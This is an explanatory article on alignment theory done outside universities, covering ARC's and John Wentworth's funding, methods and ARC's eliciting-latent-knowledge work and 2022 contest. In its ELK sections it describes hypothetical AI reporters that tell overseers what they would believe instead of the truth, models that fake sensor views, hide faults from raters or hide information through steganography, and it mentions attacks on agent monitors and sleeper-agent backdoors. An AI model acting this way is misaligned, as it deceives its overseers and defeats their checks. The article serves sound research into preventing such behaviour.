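# Theory-first AI alignment research outside universities: the Alignment Research Center and grant-funded independent researchers

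## What is foundational alignment research, and why was some of it done outside universities?

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because modern AI systems learn their behaviour through training instead of having it written line by line. Developers set up a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network scores well on examples. A good score shows that the network gives the right answers in training, but not what it will do elsewhere or whether it gives those answers for the reason its developers intended.

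Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI until January 2021, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". He calls this intent alignment. Under this definition, a well-meaning system that makes mistakes is still aligned, while a very competent system that works towards something else is not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, expects current training methods to produce severe misalignment once computers and datasets grow large enough.

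### What makes the research foundational

Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. In a March 2026 study, for example, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings are concrete and others can check them, but they concern one set of systems at one date.

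Foundational research looks for definitions and theorems that should still hold for systems far more capable than today's. In *ARC is hiring!*, a job notice from early 2022, the Alignment Research Center said it wanted strategies that would work "regardless of how far we scaled up ML" (machine learning), and however the models turned out to work inside. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for such work. Its list of foundational topics includes the theory of agents (systems that act towards goals), formal safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). The list also includes experiments that inform any of these topics, so foundational research differs from other alignment research more in purpose than in method.

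John Wentworth, an independent researcher who received his first grant in 2019, explains in *The Plan* (2023) what a foundational definition has to withstand. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking information through stray radio signals, and designs it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper can still recover the secret from subtler statistics, because correlation measures only one kind of dependence. For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The covariance is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero, yet anyone who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], measures every kind of dependence. It is about 0.92 bits in this example, and it equals zero only when X and Y are independent.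 An engineer who reduces it to zero has therefore closed the leak against every eavesdropper. Wentworth would like mathematical tools of that quality for alignment.

Wentworth allows some imprecision. Suppose U(x) is how good an outcome x really is, V(x) is the stand-in that a system maximises, and the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the outcome with the highest V and b the outcome with the highest U, then U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε, so the system loses at most 2ε by maximising V instead of U. This guarantee fails if V is badly wrong for even one region of outcomes, because a strong optimiser tends to end up there. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory that made heaps of useless tacks when planners counted nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they weighed them.

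Wentworth argues that the usual engineering method of building systems, watching them fail and repairing them breaks down when nobody notices the fault. If ten rounds of testing missed a problem, the eleventh will probably miss it too, and training on human ratings can reward a model for hiding its faults from the raters. He adds that developers will solve the visible problems anyway, so extra effort does the most good on the hidden ones. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the dangerous faults will stay hidden. Wentworth allows that new ways of detecting problems could make these faults fixable by trial and error, and finding such ways is partly experimental work.

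Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) take a proposed training algorithm and look for any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down. If they find one, they reject the algorithm, so they can discard most candidates on paper without implementing them. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss strategies that exploit some important structure in realistic networks. Because the researchers plan for the worst imaginable network, they may reject an algorithm that would have worked on every network anyone would actually train.

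### Two ways of paying theorists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, is the earlier and best-known organization doing alignment theory outside universities. The modern field grew from his work, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit with salaried staff and a shared agenda. Christiano (2021) introduced it on 26 April 2021 in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, writing, "For now it's just me". He planned to build a small theory team, and thought there was a good chance that alignment would improve greatly within a few years and that leading AI companies would adopt the improvements. ARC had two researchers in early 2022. It now lists five full-time researchers and one person in operations, with Christiano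 as executive director.

ARC once also housed ARC Evals, a team that tested what AI models could do when they acted on their own. The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave, and on 4 December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit under the name METR. ARC kept the theoretical work, so METR's many reports on current models are poor evidence of what salaried theorists produce.

Wentworth works under the other arrangement, in which one person or a pair lives on renewable grants. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and settled on alignment and the theory of agency within about a year. David Lorell later became his research partner. In *How to get into independent research on alignment agency*, a guide for people who might follow him, Wentworth says independence means being self-employed and also having no template, so the researcher has to work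 out which problems matter and how to attack them. He publishes most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked discussion sites that allow comments but have no formal peer review.

The two founders differ in training and experience as well as source of income. Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley and had run a team at OpenAI, while Wentworth never went to graduate school. Comparing their results therefore can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of the people.

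### The case for working without publication pressure

Wentworth's main reason is that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers do not yet agree on the problems, the methods or what counts as progress. In his words, "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems". Referees judge submissions by the standards of a field, but alignment researchers still have to invent those standards. Wentworth argues that someone outside the existing institutions is not bound by their agendas and can look for a new frame.

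People who do want peer review agree that early theory has lacked a suitable venue. MacKinlay and Riedel aim their journal at work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a standard benchmark. *An alignment journal features and policies*, which describes the journal's plans, adds that people at traditional journals often do not know the alignment literature, and that conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding.

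A researcher who needs a paper every few months has reason to choose projects that are sure to be finished. One reader of Wentworth's guide lists the "publication rut" among academia's faults, along with confinement to minor problems that are easy to grasp. Writing papers also takes time. Jacob Hilton of ARC told Transformer that a person who expects human-level AI within two years might feel "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take three months. Such delay matters more for tests of a model that will soon be out of date than for a theorem. These accounts all come from people who chose to work outside universities, and none of them measured how deadlines affect the choice of problems.

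Freedom should also make it easier to abandon a failing idea. Wentworth gives an example in *The Plan*. Theorists often begin by looking for the part of the world that behaves like an agent and then inferring its goal. He tested a much simplified version of this approach on biologists' equations for how *E. coli* bacteria steer towards chemicals, searching for a small statistical model inside the larger system. The answer was extremely unstable numerically because too many different solutions fitted. He concluded, without a referee's involvement, that the usual definition of an agent leaves out constraints that our intuitions depend on. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also changed course. *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, an earlier statement of its agenda, emphasised formal explanations that could flag anomalous behaviour on new inputs, and in 2025 the staff turned to a narrower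 and more testable goal.

Grants free researchers from the pressure to publish finished results, but researchers have to explain their unfinished work instead. Wentworth tells newcomers that grantmakers want a clear account of the field's most important problems and of how the applicant will solve them. A researcher who changes direction has to give that account again. He thinks this demand is healthier than its academic counterpart, since in his experience academics learn to invent a story that nobody checks about how their research will help the world. He also warns that explaining one's frames, tools and strategy takes a lot of writing.

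### The case against

Researchers who defend publication reply that referees, rivals and deadlines improve work in ways that authors cannot manage alone. Referees are less invested in a proof than its author, rivals gain by finding its flaws, and deadlines force authors to state vague ideas clearly enough to be proved wrong. One reader of *How to get into independent research on alignment agency* drew a different conclusion from Wentworth's premise that the field lacks a paradigm. The reader argued that its members should work on giving it one, with concrete problems and measurable quality, so that many academics can join. The same reader feared that people would stay too long at the level of research agendas, and observed that good work takes longer without a supervisor.

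David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made a similar argument in *Publish or perish*, a 2023 LessWrong post. He had asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues. According to Transformer, one typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Another was that they did not know how to write such papers. In the comments, one reader concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow. Another objected that such a condition could be unwise even if funders had the power to impose it.

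Insularity can lead researchers to duplicate existing work. Specialists in language processing complained, to Transformer's reporter or in print, that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. Their complaint concerns experimental work, but the risk is at least as great for a theorist who borrows from statistics, physics and economics at once.

The most damaging evidence comes from Wentworth's own guide, where he writes that experienced researchers ignore most posts that do not look promising to them, partly because explaining what is wrong takes so much work. An author who hears nothing therefore cannot tell whether readers found no error or never looked. The planners of the new journal likewise call the feedback on forums "extremely uneven and illegible", and say that only the most popular pieces get deep expert review.

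Peer review falls well short of the ideal. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly have ChatGPT do it. Most venues then reduce the reviews to a decision to accept or reject. Deadlines get reviews written but also lead to sloppy ones. At the 2025 conference ODYSSEY, the journal's planners instead offered reviewers $200 for a useful report, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public summary. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The planners could not tell whether the money or the conference deadline had made the first reports prompt.

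Much of the dispute is about whether a competent outsider can judge work in a field without shared standards. That depends on the kind of work. A mathematician who thinks a definition is pointless can still find a gap in a proof about it. The lack of a paradigm is therefore a good reason to keep early problem statements from referees, but not theorems.

### Output, external legibility and feedback

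Output means the definitions, theorems, algorithms, experiments and problem statements that a research program produces. If Wentworth is right, theorists free of publication pressure should come up with problems and concepts that no conference would have rewarded, and should abandon dead ends quickly. His critics would expect these theorists to produce many agendas and few finished results.

External legibility is how easily a competent researcher outside the program can find, understand and judge its work. Krueger's argument implies that work written for colleagues and friends will have low external legibility. Wentworth has reason to expect better, since a theorist without a recognised paradigm must explain everything from the beginning to get paid at all. Counting papers would not measure legibility well, because a carefully explained blog post may be easier to follow than a conference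 paper but harder for a stranger to find.

Feedback here means anything that can show researchers they are wrong, such as a failed test, a counterexample, a referee's report or a refused grant. One commenter on Wentworth's guide had blogged about alignment for about a year when a fund turned down his application and told him exactly what it lacked. That was useful feedback on his plan, but it would not have caught a false lemma. Those who defend the freedom of working outside universities need to show that colleagues, experiments and forum readers catch such errors about as early as referees would. If their critics are right, mistakes should survive for years, until an outsider happens to look.

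### Timeline, 2021–2026

- **2021.** Christiano left OpenAI in January and announced ARC in April.
- **2022.** ARC began the year with two researchers and a new report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its training could reward a convincing falsehood.
- **2023.** ARC Evals left to become METR. In *The Plan*, Wentworth named the study of natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would converge on, as his main work of recent years.
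- **2025.** The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025) described the new goal: to understand a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Hilton ran ARC during this period, while Christiano worked on AI safety for the US government.
- **2026.** In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the staff reported a method that beats random sampling on wide networks with random weights, without running the network once. Christiano, by now back at the head of ARC, also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. MacKinlay and Riedel announced their journal.

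## Who paid for the work, and what did they ask in return?

Some of the same donors funded both the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and independent researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given money to ARC, to Wentworth and Lorell, and to a fund that supported Wentworth earlier. The funding differed more in how it was given than in who gave it. ARC received large sums for general support and used them to pay salaries, while independent researchers applied for smaller grants in their own names, sometimes for six months at a time.

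### ARC's donors and staff

ARC's budget was small at first. In 2021 it took in $475,650 and spent $153,352, according to Grantable, a site that summarises charities' tax filings. For 2022, Intellispect, a similar site, lists revenue of $4.5 million, expenses of $1.4 million and a staff of eight. For 2023, Cause IQ lists revenue of $10,043,597, expenses of $6,272,135 and 28 employees.

The 2023 figures include ARC Evals, now METR, so they cover much more than a theory group. Expenses rose again in 2024, to $9,054,183, but according to Grantable, about half of that was a single $4.5 million grant that ARC paid out. METR is a plausible recipient. ARC's other costs were roughly $4.5 million, including $328,284 in pay for its president.

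Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was an early supporter. It recommended $265,000 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records another $1,250,000 over two years. Tallinn gave more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for him and other donors. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for ARC. Cause IQ also lists $1,846,000 from the charity Founders Pledge and $1,500,000 from Effective Ventures Foundation USA. These grants total about $7 million, less than half of the $15 million that ARC took in from 2021 to 2023, so it must have had other substantial gifts.

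ARC also returned a $1.25 million grant it had received early in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The grant was equal to more than a quarter of ARC's revenue that year. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, ARC's staff wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors, and that ARC would set it aside until it could return it responsibly. By 2024 ARC had paid it to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. The staff said the decision was straightforward because ARC had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. They thought it would be harder for organisations that had already spent their FTX money and had poorer prospects of raising more. A researcher living on one grant would usually be in that weaker position.

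### Wentworth's and Lorell's grants

Much of the public record of Wentworth's early funding comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, in which a small team of managers gives away pooled donations. The fund's report *May 2021* (2021) lists a $35,000 grant for him to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that such shared concepts exist. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one did not score it.

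Later that year he received $50,000 as a six-month salary for general research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021* that the managers approved of the open-ended purpose but feared that it might include work a charity could not legally fund. They recommended the grant to a private donor instead, and said they planned to make similar grants through the fund itself in future. They also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. The manager responsible knew little about Eziz and based the decision on the value of having more people work with Wentworth.

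The sums were much larger by 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell, both from Tallinn. The full amount for Wentworth's research was less than the ARC president's pay for 2024. Neither recommendation specifies a project or a length of time. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, receives the money on the researchers' behalf.

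Neither researcher appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2023 and 2024. They may still have received funding, because some grants come from private donors and the Long-Term Future Fund lets recipients opt out of public reports.

### How a grant works

Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund describe a project and ask for a sum. Since mid-2021 they have been able to apply at any time instead of waiting for a round, a change Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021*. One manager usually takes the lead and may read the applicant's earlier work, ask for references and arrange a conversation. Managers with a close connection to the applicant don't vote. From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of applications, or half of those that passed a first screening, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The median response time was 29 days. Over those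 16 months the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each.

Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for independent alignment research cover between three months and a year. The reporting duties are light. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) mentions reviews that recipients send to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then ran the fund. Fund managers also write public explanations of their decisions and show them to recipients before publication.

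To stay funded, a researcher has to win another grant, and is judged mainly on what they did with the last one. When Tegan McCaslin, who studies the prospects for AI progress, asked for a third grant, a fund manager read one of her two earlier reports and skimmed the draft of the other. The manager praised her judgement but complained that both projects had very few data points. The fund then gave her $80,401. The manager's comments were closer to a referee's report than the feedback most forum posts receive, although the manager was also deciding whether to fund her.

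The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead asks each of its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to estimate how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, given what that applicant already has. This value normally falls as funding grows, since the first $50,000 may keep a researcher at work and the fifth $50,000 may only add comfort. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, a computer program uses these estimates to allocate money on behalf of each recommender in turn. The recommenders then discuss the results and revise their estimates, while the donor decides how much to trust each recommender.

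An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender more than general approval, and the fund says it designed the process this way. This suits research in a field that has no agreed framework yet, where a panel that had to agree might reject every unusual idea. It also means a grant from this fund is weak evidence that experts in general think well of the work.

Applicants can get some money sooner through a "speculation grant", which the fund subtracts from the final award. By the end of the 2025 round, Wentworth had already been promised $200,000 of his $258,000 this way, and Lorell $130,000 of his $230,000.

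### Judging theory that managers cannot check

Fund managers say they often judge the person instead of the theory. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI and a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, found Wentworth's project exciting but said he would have supported it anyway, because people who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow ideas others do not find exciting. He also relied on the enthusiasm of two MIRI theorists, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, because he considered MIRI's researchers good judges of this kind of work.

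Hubinger applied the same reasoning to a project he doubted. David Reber had asked for $3,273 to extend a theoretical design for a cautious AI agent. Hubinger suspected that the design's guarantees would not hold in modern neural networks, but he backed the grant partly because Reber would work with Michael Cohen, who had a record of useful research.

Adam Gleave, another manager, described a similar difficulty with Adam Shimi, who was moving into alignment from the theory of distributed computing. Gleave did not know that field well enough to assess Shimi's papers, so he relied on Shimi's more recent writing about AI. He said he sets a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because few people are productive in isolation. It helped that Hubinger was giving Shimi about an hour of informal mentoring a week. Shimi received $60,000 for a year.

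A reputation can summarise many small judgements by people who have read the work closely. In alignment theory, the judges came from a small circle, and consulting more of them will not reveal any mistaken assumption they share with the applicant. The overlap between judges and researchers continued in 2025, when MIRI's leaders Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon were among the six recommenders on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track.

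The manager who assessed McCaslin described the risks of spending years on such grants. The work may drift from what the field needs, the researcher may get too little feedback, and good results may go unread because no organisation circulates them. The manager recommended publishing more unfinished work, but that will help only if competent readers respond.

### A university post and a government grant

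An assistant professor in the United States usually has about six years before the university decides whether to grant tenure, a nearly permanent job. In return, the university expects teaching and a record of publications. Hubinger's "sort of tenure" was a manager's intention and did not entitle Wentworth to funding the next year. A researcher on a six-month salary has to plan the next application almost as soon as the work begins, and so has reason to pick a problem that will produce results before that application is due. Short grants therefore still create pressure to publish, although a forum post may be enough.

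Government research grants typically last about three years. Outside specialists review the proposal, the researcher files annual reports, and the university keeps part of the money for overheads. A professor's salary normally continues if the next application fails. Private funders ask for less paperwork but are stricter about overheads. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund, for example, limits universities' overhead charges to 10% of a project's direct costs, while many American universities charge the government several times that rate.

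Philanthropists also pay for university research. In the round that supported Wentworth, the Long-Term Future Fund gave up to $200,000 for students and computing to David Krueger, who was starting a laboratory at Cambridge. Gleave left the money unrestricted because he thought Krueger had every incentive to choose good students and the fund might not choose better. He also expected graduates of a laboratory like this to spend six months to a year less on background reading. Independent researchers have no supervisor to select them, so the fund has to assess them directly.

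### How the early grants turned out

Few people have checked what independent grantees did with the money. Sempere looked at the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so each recipient had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each name, contacted a few people, and rated the results against what one could have expected when the grant was made. He covered 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five others, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

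| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations, but they had received only about 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, then noted that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. People who had done similar work before applying did noticeably better than the rest, which supports the managers' reliance on track records.

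The review is only a rough guide to alignment theory. The grants also paid for projects such as YouTube videos and a community centre in Moscow, and a theorem is harder to rate than a count of views. Sempere worked quickly and mostly alone, called his ratings fairly speculative, and kept most of them private to spare the recipients. The six grants with very little information available had received more than a third of the money. When he followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online, he learned that they had produced work, but it was unpublished, hard to find or hard to follow, so a productive researcher can look idle to a funder.

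### Funders in 2025 and 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund still gives a small part of its money to theory. Besides funding for Wentworth and Lorell, its 2025 round recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, $202,000 for research led by James Payor and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). These five recommendations total about $1.4 million, or 4% of the round's $34.33 million. MIRI was to receive up to $1,607,000, but $1,392,000 of that depended on other people's donations, which Tallinn promised to match. The fund introduced these matching pledges that year, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in their evaluations.

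A theorist cannot count on a similar sum from one round to the next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) had listed only $54,000 for MIRI and $103,000 for Eisenstat. It listed $197,000 for ARC, less than a tenth of the figure for late 2022. The 2025 list does not include ARC, possibly only because ARC did not apply.

Governments have also started to pay for alignment theory. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in 2025 and has invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory and learning theory. Like most government programmes, it funds proposed projects, so it is a better fit for theorists who can already state a problem precisely than for those still working out how to frame one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its managers decide by majority vote,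 but it supports only work that might prevent suffering on a vast scale.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund budgeted $10–20 million for its 2026 main track, with six recommenders and an application deadline of 22 April. It expected to announce recommendations in September, so applicants would wait about five months unless they won a speculation grant first.

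## What came of ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge?

ARC's first major publication was *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long report in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows when they cannot check its answers. They were optimistic that a year's work would bring them much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. Nobody has yet found a solution that meets their standard, but other researchers have taken up the problem, and several groups have run experiments on it.

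### The diamond in the vault

The report uses an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them.

The system's core is a neural network called the predictor. It takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another network learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

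People rate each plan by what the video shows, not by what happens in the room. If one plan stops the robber and another lets the robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, both videos look the same and both plans get the same rating. Extra cameras might help for a while, but a capable enough system could find a plan that fakes the view from all of them. Christiano and colleagues also disliked the idea of continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system meant to guard it.

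The predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without working out that the robber would put up a picture. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. This knowledge is latent, meaning it is somewhere in the network's internal calculations but not in the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, people can reject every plan for which it answers no.

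### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. People label what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The developers hope the reporter will stay honest when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

To find out how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Once it knows some of the variables, the predictor can assign probabilities to the rest. The people who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. For example, the predictor may have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's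 location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

An honest reporter would be a *direct translator*, which would search the predictor's variables for the diamond and set the person's variable to match. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to calculate what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | In the training data? | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
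|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Yes | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which nobody can label correctly. By definition, the human simulator gives the same answer as people in every situation. If people and the predictor are both right about every training situation, the direct translator also matches people's labels there. Neither reporter then makes any training errors, so the data give the training procedure no reason to prefer the direct translator, which is the honest one. If people mislabel even one training situation, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

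### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC treats this kind of research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor and the people might reason, and a bad reporter that the strategy could produce in that case. The builder can object that the case is implausible or contradicts itself. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another strategy.

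A case counts only if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question that the predictor has the information to answer. This rule lets the players avoid most arguments about what it means for a network to know something. They also leave out many details, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, assuming they could supply them if necessary.

One proposal in the report improves the training data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool people watching the video, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

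The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which uses only human knowledge but applies it much more thoroughly. It checks all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. The simulator will fail later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more science. But training a network may uncover such facts with far less computation than any process people can follow, and ARC wants a strategy that takes only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system. Even if people could adopt the best available model of the world, it might contain no variable for diamonds or robbers. ARC calls such a gap between human concepts and a network's concepts an ontology mismatch.

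Because of these failures, ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that training would also have to take account of how the reporter computes its answers. The simplest way is to penalise complexity, but this may favour the human simulator when the predictor is large. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whose complexity is some fixed amount c. A direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary may grow with the size N of the predictor. If the dictionary's complexity is kN, the human simulator is simpler whenever N is greater than c/k.

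A subtler proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips some time later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people believe. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, which should give the direct translator a smaller penalty.

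The breaker then imagines a more careful robber, who takes over the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not steal it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the strategy can produce a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will answer "safe" even when the robber steals the diamond.

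### Why ARC wanted a solution for the worst case

An obvious objection is that such cases may never arise, because real networks may share enough of our concepts that honest answers are the easiest ones to learn. One contest entrant thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster than to discard each one after a single counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a method which works on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. Today's models are too weak to show some of these failures, so experiments on them cannot rule the failures out. Even if the search for a worst-case solution fails, developers learn from it which failures to look for.

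ARC's best argument is for using a Bayes net as a simplified model. Real neural networks are much messier, but it would be odd if a strategy produced honest reporters in them and failed in a tidy Bayes net. Anyone who trusts such a strategy should be able to say what about real networks makes honesty easier.

This argument is weaker when a counterexample needs several unlucky conditions at once. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for its 2022 contest, lists nine conditions that a strategy had to handle all at once, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible. In one, the predictor's Bayes net is vastly larger than the human one but has a shorter description. In another, nothing anyone does after the tampering can reveal it. ARC gives good reasons to study such a world, but little evidence that we live in it. Christiano put the chance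 that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge. A strategy that handled every known counterexample would win $5,000, even if ARC could then think of a new counterexample. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked very promising or took a new idea to defeat.

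According to its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Nobody won the top prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. These awards totaled $274,000, about a fifth of ARC's expenses for the year.

The most popular winning idea, which ARC credits to 16 people or teams, was to reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from them. A human simulator leaves out whatever people would miss, so its answers should be less useful. The counterexample is steganography, in which a reporter hides information in its choice of words. If the rules prevented that, the reporter could hide it in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

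Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a series of robbers might put a fake screen in front of the camera, each faster than the last. The ninth is just slow enough for the camera to catch, while the tenth finishes between two frames. The direct translator describes these almost identical events in almost the same way, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the predictor may store its knowledge in a form where a tiny change greatly alters the meaning, as adding "not" to a sentence does. An honest reporter would then also have to change its answers abruptly.

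Four other ideas also won prizes:

| Idea | Entrants | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that read many of the predictor's internal values | Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang and others | It may take fewer values to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; an anonymous entrant | The best compression may itself rely on simulating people |
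| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then check that the consequences make sense | Abram Demski | The reporter can read the change as a coded instruction and make up consistent answers |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Derek Shiller; Oam Patel | A stronger predictor may start to reason in a new way that the old translation does not cover |

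Most proposals resembled ideas that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how similar they would be. This may be because there are few natural approaches, or because everyone had read the same report. ARC was also the only judge, and said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls".

According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, when ARC consisted of Christiano and Xu. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for Hilton and $5,000 for a proposal he wrote with Holly Mandel. Hilton later joined ARC's staff, and Barnes led ARC Evals.

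Others went elsewhere in the field. Marks now works at Anthropic. Jermyn and Schiefer co-wrote *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of language models with hidden harmful behaviour. James Payor, who won a prize for the idea of helping another AI, was one of the theorists the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025. Several winners had worked on alignment before the contest, including Demski at MIRI and Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar at DeepMind, so it is hard to tell how many careers the contest changed.

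### Searching for truth inside language models

A university group ran the first well-known experiment on the problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify what a language model treats as true without using its answers or any labelled data. They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They then trained a probe, a small formula that converts this activity into a probability that the statement is true.

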